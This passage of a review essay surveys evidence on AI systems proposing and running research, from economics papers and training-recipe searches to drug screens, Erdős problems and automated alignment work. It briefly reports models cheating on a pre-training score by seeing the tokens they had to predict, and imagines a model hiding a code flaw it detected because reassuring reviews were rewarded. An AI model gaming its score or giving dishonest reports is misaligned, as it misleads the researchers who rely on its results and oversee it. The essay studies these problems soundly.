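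The share of ideas that connect separate work rose from 49.7 to 71.1 per cent when Qwen3-8B worked through the problem before answering, so more reasoning didn't help bring it down. In a test on 1,000 papers, replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full earlier papers also raised the share for both models tested.

### Economics papers that a machine can finish alone

The AI papers in *The Ideation Bottleneck* come from *Project APE*, an attempt by the University of Zurich's Social Catalyst Lab to automate the evaluation of public policies. Claude Opus 4.6 proposes the ideas, fetches the data, runs the analysis and drafts the papers, and other models help review them. *The Ideation Bottleneck* compares 912 of these papers with 41 from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

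The AI papers use difference-in-differences more often than the human papers do (74 per cent against 24 per cent). This method estimates a policy's effect by comparing changes in two places, only one of which adopted the policy. Suppose a city bans cars from its centre and shop sales rise by 4 per cent, while sales in a similar city without a ban rise by 6 per cent. The estimated effect of the ban is 4 minus 6, or −2 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if sales in the two cities would have grown at the same rate without the ban.

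The APE system searches for policy changes that suit this kind of analysis. According to *Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026), it also collects data only through public online interfaces, with no manual collection for individual studies. It can therefore pursue only questions that existing data can answer without fieldwork, a cost restriction much like the one in the Stanford trials. Randomised trials, in which economists often have to recruit participants and deliver a programme, make up 10 per cent of the human papers and 0.2 per cent of the AI papers.

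Part of the AI papers' weakness in execution was in data quality, where they trailed the human papers by 1.05 standard deviations. The scoring guide ranks administrative records highest for data quality, and economists often need permission to use such records. On robustness checks, which mostly require more computation on data the system already has, the difference was only 0.08 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

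The restriction could also lower the quality of the ideas. *The Ideation Bottleneck* argues that a system that relies on one method will ask only questions that suit that method. This is plausible but untested. A comparison limited to difference-in-differences papers could help separate the choice of method from the quality of the question, but only about ten of the human papers use that method.

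The gap of 2.23 standard deviations in idea quality is based on scores from two specially trained language models. Each model estimated, from the summaries, the probability that each idea was "exceptional". The estimates averaged 47.1 per cent for human papers and 16.5 per cent for AI papers. The AI papers averaged 30.9 per cent with one model and 2.1 per cent with the other, but both models scored the human papers about 30 percentage points higher than the AI papers.

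Both models were trained to judge quality by journal prestige, using records of which journals published which papers, mostly in management research. The human papers came from prestigious economics journals, so the score partly measures how closely an idea resembles what such journals publish, and an excellent but unusual idea could score poorly.

*Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) tested a language model as a referee, collecting 27,090 evaluations of economics submissions while varying the quality of the papers and the details about their authors. The model could tell better papers from worse ones, but its evaluations were biased. The summaries in *The Ideation Bottleneck* leave out the authors, which removes one possible source of bias but not a preference for familiar topics or phrasing.

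Zampa studied the same project and found some support for the argument that exposure to a literature helps models. He measured how closely each paper resembled its 100 nearest neighbours among 1.7 million economics abstracts. AI papers in crowded parts of the literature did better in the project's tournament, where Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite compares papers in pairs. He found no significant relationship for human papers, but 41 papers were too few to rule one out. Crowded topics may also have more public data or suit standard methods better, so training text may not explain the AI papers' advantage there.

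### Finished papers against raw ideas

In all three studies, authors and reviewers had filtered out many human ideas before publication, whereas the AI ideas went through at most some automated checks. That selection alone could produce a gap as large as the one in economics. Suppose the scores of AI and human ideas were normally distributed with the same average, and journals published only the highest-scoring 5 per cent of human ideas. The published ideas would still average about two standard deviations above the AI ideas. Real journals also consider execution, and their referees disagree, so they select ideas less precisely than in this example. Still, the 2.23 figure can't show that economists' ordinary ideas are better than a model's.

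Researchers who treat distance from published work as a fault may penalise good ideas that everyone missed. Zhong and colleagues tested this by comparing AI proposals with 2026 papers from four areas of computing. They measured how much of each human idea's content appeared in the AI proposals, and found only 18 per cent as much overlap as among the human papers themselves. Experts who didn't know the source of each proposal gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. In these areas, the unmatched proposals looked like weaker ideas rather than missed opportunities, though nobody carried them out.

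The experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. The Stanford execution study found a similar weakness, but here the human ideas came from finished papers, written after the researchers knew what had worked.

The four areas also allow a rough check on expensive topics within computing, because experiments on world models can need far more computing power than many studies of code generation. When the AI agents could see one another's proposals, those using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached 28 per cent of the human level on world models and 16 per cent on code generation. The order reversed for agents using Llama 4 Scout, which reached 28 per cent on world models and 33 per cent on code generation.

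## Experiments run by machines, including model training

In the Stanford group's execution study, each project cost about $2,850, most of it for labour. An automated executor is an AI system that turns a written idea into code, runs the experiment and reports the result. It removes most of the labour cost, but the computing cost remains.

The same group later built a system to run experiments automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it to test ideas for training language models, which the prompting trials had excluded as too expensive. In one of their two tasks, each idea took eight graphics processors (GPUs) 25 minutes, or 3.3 GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $10 per idea, plus the cost of having a language model write the code. A lab could test more than 800 ideas for the price of three human-run projects.

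### From a written idea to the next round

In both tasks, a model tries to improve a working training program. The first task is pre-training, in which a small model with 124 million parameters learns from raw text. The program's score is the validation loss, which measures how badly this small model predicts text it hasn't seen. The second task is post-training, which adapts a model that has already learned from text. The program uses a common algorithm called GRPO to make a model with 1.5 billion parameters better at mathematics. This model writes several answers to each problem, and GRPO makes the answers that score above their average more likely. The program's score is the trained model's accuracy on a set of maths problems.

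In each round, a language model writes 80 ideas for pre-training or 50 for post-training. For each idea, a model reads the existing program and writes ten alternative sets of edits. If a set can't be applied to the program, the model is given the error log and can revise its edits up to twice. The executor takes the first set that can be applied, waits for free GPUs and starts the training run, which returns a score unless it crashes.

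The scores shape the next round of ideas. Some combine earlier ideas that beat the original program, and the rest have to differ from a sample of what the model has already tried. The split starts even, then shifts towards combining. With GPT-5 on the pre-training task, three rounds with this feedback found a better recipe than the same number of ideas written without it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the code for 50 of its own ideas on each task, 90 per cent produced a score in pre-training and 84 per cent in post-training. When GPT-5 wrote the code for Sonnet's ideas, the shares fell to 78 and 42 per cent, so a crash often has more to do with the model writing the code than with the idea. A score shows only that the code finished. Reviewers in the human-run study rated how faithfully each project followed its proposal, but the completion rate includes no such check.

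### What the search found

The table shows the best results after ten rounds, with the best human results that Si and colleagues could find.

| | Post-training accuracy | Pre-training time to reach the target loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original program | 48.0% | 35.9 minutes |
| Best AI recipe | 69.4% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 19.7 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| Best human recipe | 68.8% | 2.1 minutes |

The human accuracy, 68.8 per cent, is the top entry on the leaderboard of a Stanford graduate course on language models, where students had the same task as an assignment, with the same limit on training time. The human and AI accuracies are each the best of many attempts, and Si and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy at any point in training, so the 0.6-point difference is practically a tie. The human time comes from the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train the small model as fast as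 possible. By December 2025 its best entry took about a ninth as long as the AI recipe.

Sonnet's winning recipe dropped two components of GRPO and tuned the settings carefully. Opus's combined several changes to the model's design with tuned settings and weights averaged from different points in training. Neither recipe was a conceptual breakthrough.

Most of the ideas didn't help. In post-training, those that changed the algorithm averaged between 44.5 and 46.5 per cent, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 48.0 for the original program. Testing an idea with the executor takes so few resources that a few good ideas in several hundred are enough, but the executor doesn't fix the weakness that the human-run study found in AI ideas. Nobody ran a matching set of human ideas through the executor, so the low success rate can't show that models have worse ideas than people.

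More recent models have done better on a related task. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps. This version allows changes mainly to the optimizer, the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training. The starting program needed 3,290 steps, and the latest claimed human record was 2,600. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 in just under nine days, without internet access. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

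### Why the ideas became more alike

Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which updates the model based on its ideas' scores. They trained Qwen3-30B, an open model, on batches of 128 ideas about pre-training. The average score rose, but the best score in each batch didn't. The number of ideas that were versions of the same two simple changes grew from 51 of 128 at the start to 119 after 68 rounds of training.

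A crash scored zero, which gave the model a strong incentive to avoid ideas that were difficult to code. Ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model's reasoning became shorter during training. In the prompting trials, people filtered out ideas that were expensive to run by choosing the topic and writing the instructions. Here the scoring filtered out ideas that were hard to implement, even within a topic the executor could handle.

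Cheap tests can still add up to a large total cost. At 3.3 GPU-hours per idea, those 68 rounds would have used up to 29,000 GPU-hours, or about $87,000 at the same assumed price. That is not far below what the Stanford group paid its participants in the whole human-run study.

### Whether small gains last in large training runs

These experiments partly answer the objection about compute-heavy research by showing that AI ideas can improve model training as well as prompting. But one AI proposal in the ideation study involved retraining BLOOM, which has about 1,400 times as many parameters as the model in the pre-training task. Si and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether their best recipes work at a larger scale or on other data. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that speedrun methods would be used in real training.

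Speedups from new training methods can shrink in larger models or come from comparison with a weak baseline. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the standard one. The fastest sped up training by a factor of 1.4 for models with 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 for models with 1.2 billion. Many earlier claims of a twofold speedup had relied on a badly tuned AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate could double the speed of one widely copied recipe. The executor's pre-training result may also reflect a weak baseline, because people had already found ways to make its starting program about 17 times faster, which left plenty of easy improvements to find.

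A shrinking gain can still be worth having, because saving a tenth of the cost of training a very large model is worth far more than nearly halving the cost of a half-hour run. Muon, one of the fastest optimizers in the comparison, came out of the nanoGPT speedrun, and the developers of Kimi K2, a very large model, used a variant of it. Some gains shrink for reasons that researchers can fix. In *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), starting training from smaller random weights lowered the loss by 0.05 in a model with 0.1 billion parameters but by only 0.003 in one with 1.5 billion. The benefit returned once the researchers removed two obstacles in the model's design.

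Small runs can also fail to reveal good ideas. This seems to have happened with Canon layers, which mix each word's representation with those of the few words before it. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that in typical academic experiments, with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of text, their benefit could not be distinguished from random variation between runs. With at least ten times as much text, of higher quality, models with Canon layers did better in every matched comparison at 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They gained between 1.3 and 2.9 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed something very similar during the pre-training search, but an executor that judges ideas by 25-minute runs could easily discard such an idea. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises the same problem for training research in general, since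 improvements that depend on scale may look modest until someone pays for a large run.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, are more optimistic, arguing that small experiments mislead mainly because researchers tune them too little. They used models of 4 to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no usable pattern, but with 256 they could predict the larger models' loss accurately. Few people run that many, but an automated executor could. The method also gave a clear answer to a design question that had taken the field years to settle. However, 268 million parameters is still small, and Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate further. They also limit their claim to changes in the model, and expect research on training data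 to need other methods.

Some direct evidence suggests that machine-found recipes for training data carry over to larger models. In *AutoData* (2026), an AI agent spent a few hundred steps searching for ways to select training text, testing each on a small model. Its best recipes beat human-designed ones and worked at several larger sizes. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared how seven recipes ranked on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and on one with 7 billion. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.82, but the top two recipes changed places and the third fell to fifth on the larger model.

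These studies suggest that a small run can separate very good recipes from very bad ones, at least for training data. Small runs are much less reliable for choosing between recipes of similar quality or predicting the size of a gain. None of the studies tested an AI-written idea in a training run as large as those leading AI companies now carry out.

### Research questions without a score

Both Stanford training tasks came with a score, so the models never had to decide what would count as an answer. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an agent without such a score. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two NeurIPS conference submissions that were not yet public. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a supply of GPU time to write a paper. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

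One question was whether a language model's personality traits can be measured and controlled by editing its weights. The other was how to raise an alarm when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6.

The failures had little to do with the agents' starting hypotheses, which both reviewers thought resembled their own early approaches. The engineering wasn't the problem either. The agents repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and people intervened only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

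The agents lacked judgment about evidence. In the personality project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. It picked five traits by hand, such as cheerful and formal, and measured them mainly by counting words typical of each trait, which the reviewer thought might be circular. In the alarm project, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". AI reviewers that the agents consulted had pointed out many of the same faults, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

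A second system, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated most of these mistakes on the alarm question, though it found a realistic dataset. It made the opposite budgeting error, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own solutions, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't report that they had made no progress. More time might have helped, since the original authors had worked for months, but the reviewers objected mostly to the choice of experiments rather than their number. Stronger models have appeared since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

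Judgment matters in scored tasks too. Prime Intellect found that almost all its models came up with the same winning ideas, and that the best models ran better experiments. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one noisy run or treated their own coding errors as proof that the idea was bad. *TrainExplorer* (2026) describes agents that rarely leave their first strategy when they post-train small models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, switched strategy only 9.5 per cent of the time. In *Athanor* (2026), agents recombined known training methods successfully but seldom checked whether the answers in their training data were correct. A score lets agents recover from some of these errors, because bad decisions lead to worse scores.

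### From cheap topics to topics with a score

Machine-run studies select topics that a program can score automatically and quickly, whereas human-run studies select topics that need little labour and computing. Kirgis and colleagues single out 15 earlier projects in their overview of automated AI research and class 12 of them, including one on alignment, as automatically verifiable. Only three relied on human reviewers.

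Some topics, such as a prompting method for maths problems, pass both kinds of selection, but each kind also admits topics that the other excludes. Testing hundreds of training recipes would be impractical for 43 volunteers but suits an executor well. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents carried out about 10,000 runs in two weeks, at an average of 1.4 GPU-hours each. The personality question needs only modest computing, but an executor can't search for an answer because there is no agreed measure of how good an answer is. The analysis papers that Si and colleagues excluded from their first trial are just as hard to include in a machine-run study.

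Even where a score exists, it may be too narrow. While developing the pre-training task, Si and colleagues several times caught models lowering the loss by letting the trained model see the words it was supposed to predict, so they changed how the program measured the loss. Gains made without cheating can also be specific to the test. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) had agents improve small models using one set of benchmarks and then tested those models on others. Across five domains, the versions that did best on the first set gained an average of 2.3 points on the second with Claude Code and 0.6 with OpenAI's Codex, and lost 0.3 with a third agent.

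The need for fast runs limits the choice of topics as much as the need for a measurable score. Ten rounds of 25-minute runs take a little over four hours of training if enough GPUs are free. If each run took a month, the same search would take ten months, and every failed idea would be expensive again. Training a large model is therefore still impractical for both kinds of study, even though its loss is as easy to measure as a small model's.

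## Laboratory and theoretical research: discoveries without a human comparison

Laboratory experiments, like large training runs, are too slow and expensive for researchers to run hundreds of them and keep the best. Teams that build AI systems for biology tend to test a handful of the systems' ideas and report the results. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes large-scale experimental validation as infeasible because it takes so much time and money. Scientists in Bao and colleagues' survey rated thousands of AI-generated hypotheses in biology and medicine, but nobody tested them.

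These teams also have little reason to add a human comparison. A group looking for a leukaemia drug wants one that works, and testing an equal number of drugs chosen by pharmacologists would roughly double its laboratory costs, mainly to learn how AI's choices compare with experts'.

In mathematics, where a computer can sometimes check the answer, the bigger problem is selective reporting. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, quote the mathematician Terence Tao's observation that "successes are announced and failures are not". If a company announces five solved problems without saying how many it tried, outsiders can't work out its success rate. One discovery shows that an AI system can make discoveries, but not how often it fails or whether people with the same time and money would have done better.

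### From 30 drug candidates to a few tests

Co-Scientist runs on Google's Gemini models, and its developers compared it with other models from early 2025 or before. For their first laboratory test, they had it search 2,300 approved drugs for new cancer treatments, then concentrated on acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists reviewed its 30 top-ranked suggestions and picked five, based on how each drug might act on the disease. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. All three already had some supporting evidence, and one, binimetinib, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial with patients who had already received many treatments.

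The developers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose the top three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. Non-cancerous cells needed 18 times the dose that had the same effect on the most sensitive leukaemia cells. But two of the other three types of leukaemia cell needed an even higher dose than the non-cancerous cells, so a dose large enough to treat those types might also harm healthy cells.

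In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe a system, from the research organisation FutureHouse, that also analyses the results of its experiments. They gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to study. It chose to look for drugs that help cells at the back of the eye clear away debris. After reviewing about 400 more papers, it suggested 30 existing drugs, which a language model ranked.

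The researchers tested the top five, and a compound called Y-27632 increased the cells' uptake of debris. Robin used the results to suggest more drugs, and the researchers tested ten of them. The strongest was ripasudil, a glaucoma drug that blocks the same protein as Y-27632.

| Project | Suggestions considered | Tested | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia | 30 top-ranked drugs | 5, chosen by oncologists | 3 reduced cell survival |
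| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | A ranked list | Top 3, chosen by experts | 1 reduced cell survival |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia combinations | 7 combinations | 7 | Mostly stronger together in one cell type, mixed in another |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 top-ranked drug targets, chosen by experts | Drugs for all 3 | 2 reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Robin, first round | 30 drugs | Top 5 | Y-27632 increased debris uptake |
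| Robin, second round | A further list | 10 | Ripasudil had the strongest effect |

With so few tests, the success rates are very uncertain. Three successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 15 to 95 per cent. Even a precise rate would be hard to interpret without knowing how often drugs chosen by oncologists alone, or picked at random, would pass the same test. Because oncologists chose the five drugs, the result reflects their judgment as well as Co-Scientist's output.

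People also repaired the plans, as they did in the Stanford execution study. Robin suggested testing the eye cells with labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because those were available. The estimated size of the drug's effect also depended heavily on the analysis. Robin's analysis showed that ripasudil increased debris uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis showed a 1.75-fold increase.

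None of these experiments involved patients. Ghareeb and colleagues call ripasudil a novel treatment, but their results come from cells in a dish, and many drugs that work in cells fail in later testing.

One part of the Co-Scientist evaluation did include human ideas. Biomedical experts wrote a "best guess" answer to each of 15 research questions, and Co-Scientist's own automated tournament rated these against answers from Co-Scientist and other models. Co-Scientist's answers eventually got the highest rating, but the ratings did not come from experts, and the physics comparison by Liu and colleagues suggests that AI judges can favour AI work.

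### The dispute over an enzyme

In September 2026, Anthropic announced the discovery of a new enzyme system from its new biology laboratory. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Scientists also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing technique, as an unusual repeating pattern in bacterial DNA.

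Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Over 21 hours, 950 AI agents picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an unusual enzyme.

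Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a recent doctoral graduate of the University of Copenhagen, claimed that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for his doctoral work, and The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said his team had been sharing its research with the model.

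Claude might have picked up the finding from the Copenhagen group's work, or both groups might have noticed the same pattern independently. The similarity alone can't show which happened, but a record of the model's training data and what its agents could read would help.

Co-Scientist also reproduced an unpublished finding, but its developers counted this as a success. Researchers already knew how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic resistance spread between bacterial species. They gave Co-Scientist the question with minimal background, and two days later its top-ranked answer matched theirs. Such a match could show skill or copying, depending on what the system had access to, and outsiders can rarely check that.

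The enzyme's importance is also unclear. Anthropic's researchers have not established what it does, and other scientists told Scripps News that the finding was early and incremental. Anthropic estimates that the search, which took the agents 21 hours, would take an experienced scientist weeks or months. Working out what the enzyme does requires laboratory experiments, and a faster search does not make those cheaper.

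### Solving a problem and choosing one

A research idea usually combines a question with a way to answer it. Writers in the Stanford ideation study received a topic but had to find both. Most tests of AI in mathematics supply the question, so they measure only the ability to answer it. In the enzyme search, people chose the enzyme family and the agents chose which examples to pursue, so the agents had a limited part in choosing the question.

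Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built a test from questions associated with Paul Erdős, a mathematician who posed hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues them, selected 68 that were still open in August 2026. He looked for difficult problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. A model passes by proving or disproving a statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

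Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. It disproved one statement by finding a counterexample, at a cost of $218, and proved another for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the problems. It solved none in 172 attempts on most of the other problems. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but the whole effort cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, so the cost of the successful attempts alone greatly understates the cost of a discovery.

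The test has no human comparison group. Mathematicians' earlier failure to solve the problems can't serve as one, because Bloom included only problems that nobody had solved, which guaranteed people a score of zero. Nobody measured how many of them a mathematician could solve in 72 hours, or how many other hard problems people had solved over the same decades.

Solving a given problem can still require original ideas, such as a counterexample or the insight that a method from another area applies. But Astra's two solutions don't show that it could have proposed 68 questions as interesting as Bloom's. Tang and Yang found that AI ideas seldom introduced new research questions, and the small impact gap for mathematics in their field table doesn't measure how good the questions were.

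To compare how well models and mathematicians choose questions, researchers could ask both to pose conjectures in the same area, then have experts rate the conjectures without knowing their source. The experts would still have to guess which conjectures would lead to further results.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unnamed, unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result used, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The release includes Lean proofs of many of the results, 10 summaries of the model's reasoning and figures on how many problems OpenAI tried.

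The release is more informative than most announcements because we know roughly how many problems the model attempted. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, or about 9 for every 100 problems. This ratio only roughly indicates the success rate, because some results are partial progress and a group can cover more than one problem. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published only results it judged significant enough, so the model may also have solved problems whose solutions weren't published.

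How much people helped is uncertain. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that OpenAI attributes most of the results to a single prompt given to a single agent. But the company did not publish the prompts, so other mathematicians can't check whether they contained useful hints.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but did not endorse the results.

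Later evidence supports at least part of the release. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, many of them through OpenAI's release. Bloom had chosen the problems before the release, so he can't have called them important because an AI had solved them. The list also shows how quickly a result can go out of date, since Astra had solved only two problems in the fixed-budget test published on 1 September. These counts don't give a fair comparison of the two models, because OpenAI's model worked under different conditions and didn't have to write its proofs in Lean for a result to count.

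### What a proof checker can settle

Once a proof is in Lean, a computer can check it without relying on the model or on a human referee. For the theorem as stated, this removes the gap between a promising idea and a working one, which caused so much trouble in the Stanford trials. An argument broken by a sign error would fail the check. Without formal proofs, checking takes much more work. Adamczewski and Bloom mention another project, First Proof, that needed 30 expert referees to review 39 AI submissions on ten problems.

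Writing the Lean proof can be a large project. When an OpenAI model resolved a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines, mainly because it also had to prove a deep result missing from Lean's library. A model can therefore have the right idea and still fail Epoch AI's test, especially on a budget of only $300.

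A person also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an Erdős problem in which "density" could be read in several ways. An AI system disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, and the problem remains open under a third. All the proofs were valid, but whether the system had solved Erdős's problem depended on what he meant by "density".

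Lean can't show that a result is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found solutions already in the literature. Choosing problems that experts believe are open reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee a new idea, since even a famous problem may need only a small change to a known method.

Checking a proof also can't measure how important the result is. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI had released in August with Lean proofs, none of which had been through peer review. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) says that Epoch relied on mathematicians' opinions to sort another set of open problems into tiers of significance. A count of correct proofs would treat obscure and famous problems alike. Bloom says that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed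 only straightforward changes to well-known techniques, though a few were famous.

Formal mathematics is thus more like the training tasks with automatic scores than like laboratory science. Thousands of attempts are practical because most failures use up only computing time. Much theoretical work in physics or economics can't be tested this way, because its value depends on whether its assumptions fit the world as well as on whether its conclusions follow from them.

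### The size and cost of a comparative laboratory trial

A laboratory version of the Stanford execution study would need many finished projects. For two equal groups, the usual formula for the number of ideas in each is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the groups' average scores, and σ is the standard deviation of scores within each group. The value 1.96 sets the usual 5 per cent limit on false positives, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

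Nobody has measured the difference or the standard deviation for laboratory ideas, so both have to come from the prompting trials. The finished human and AI projects differed in effectiveness by about 0.66 points, and novelty scores in the ideation study had a standard deviation of about 1.3. With these values, the sample-size formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 1.69 / 0.4356, or about 61 ideas in each group and 122 in total. With the same values, the execution study's 19 human and 24 AI projects gave it only about a 38 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

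The Stanford study cost $2,850 per project, so a trial of 122 projects would cost about $350,000 at that rate. Laboratory projects usually cost far more. The US National Institutes of Health's R21 grant, for exploratory research, usually allows up to $275,000 over two years, excluding the university's overheads. If each project cost that much, the trial would cost about $33.6 million. The R21 limit is a budget ceiling rather than a measured average. A simple cell experiment would cost much less, and an animal study or clinical trial could cost more.

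The total is also sensitive to the borrowed inputs. If the true difference were half as large, the trial would need four times as many ideas and cost about $134 million. The formula treats every idea as an independent test, so it leaves out differences between topics, which would add uncertainty to any conclusion about biology as a whole.

A trial would be much cheaper if every idea were tested with the same experiment. Pharmacologists and an AI system could each choose drugs from the same list, and technicians could test them all on the same cells without knowing who had chosen each drug. A third group of randomly chosen drugs would show how easy the test was to pass. If 60 per cent of one side's drugs worked and 40 per cent of the other's, about 95 drugs per side would be enough to detect the difference. Drug-screening laboratories routinely test far more than that.

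Such a trial would provide the human comparison that the Co-Scientist and Robin experiments lack. But like the Stanford trials, it would be affordable only because its topic is narrow. It would cover drug choice for one disease and one test, and people would already have chosen the question and the experiment.

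## What the evidence says about alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend, and to find out when they don't. Some of this work takes little more time and computing to test than a prompting method. For example, a researcher can train a small model for half an hour to refuse dangerous requests, then send it a few hundred such requests and count how often it complies. Other alignment questions can't be tested by counting, and it is hard to know whether an answer to them is right.

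### Measurable and hard-to-supervise work

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute sort research tasks by how well people can judge the results. They call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does, and fuzzy if it doesn't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise if human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Reviewers then tend to make the same mistakes, so adding reviewers may not help.

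One example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people can't reliably check, such as a security review of a million lines of code. Another is eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to report what it knows even when nobody can verify the report. A model might detect a flaw in the code but call the code safe because its trainers had rewarded reassuring reviews, and a person who can't find the flaw wouldn't be able to tell that the answer was dishonest.

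Research that is hard to supervise can cost little to do. A researcher needs no laboratory and hardly any computing to write an argument about latent knowledge, but experts may disagree for years about whether the argument is correct. A study that needs quick and reliable scores therefore can't use this kind of work.

### Safety ideas in the prompting trials

The prompting trials contain very little alignment research. Safety was the topic of five of the 49 human ideas in the ideation study by Si and colleagues, and of six of the 43 projects in the later execution study. If five human ideas were compared with five AI ideas, and scores varied as much as usual, the difference in novelty would have a margin of error of about 1.6 points, twice the AI ideas' overall lead. The six finished projects are split between human and AI ideas, and are too few for any comparison.

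A broader definition of alignment would include more of the trials, because some alignment researchers also work on hallucination, social bias and overconfidence, which overlap with the topics of factuality, bias and uncertainty. But every idea in the trials was a prompting method, whereas much alignment research is about changing the model itself through training, or working out whether its behaviour can be trusted.

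### AI agents against 28 alignment researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide much more direct evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They built automated alignment researchers (AARs) from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. These are AI agents that propose and test methods for making a model's behaviour safer. The work was part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, so the company has an interest in the result.

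The agents tried to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each behaviour, the researchers kept a test hidden from the agents.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Test kept back from the agents |
|---|---|---|
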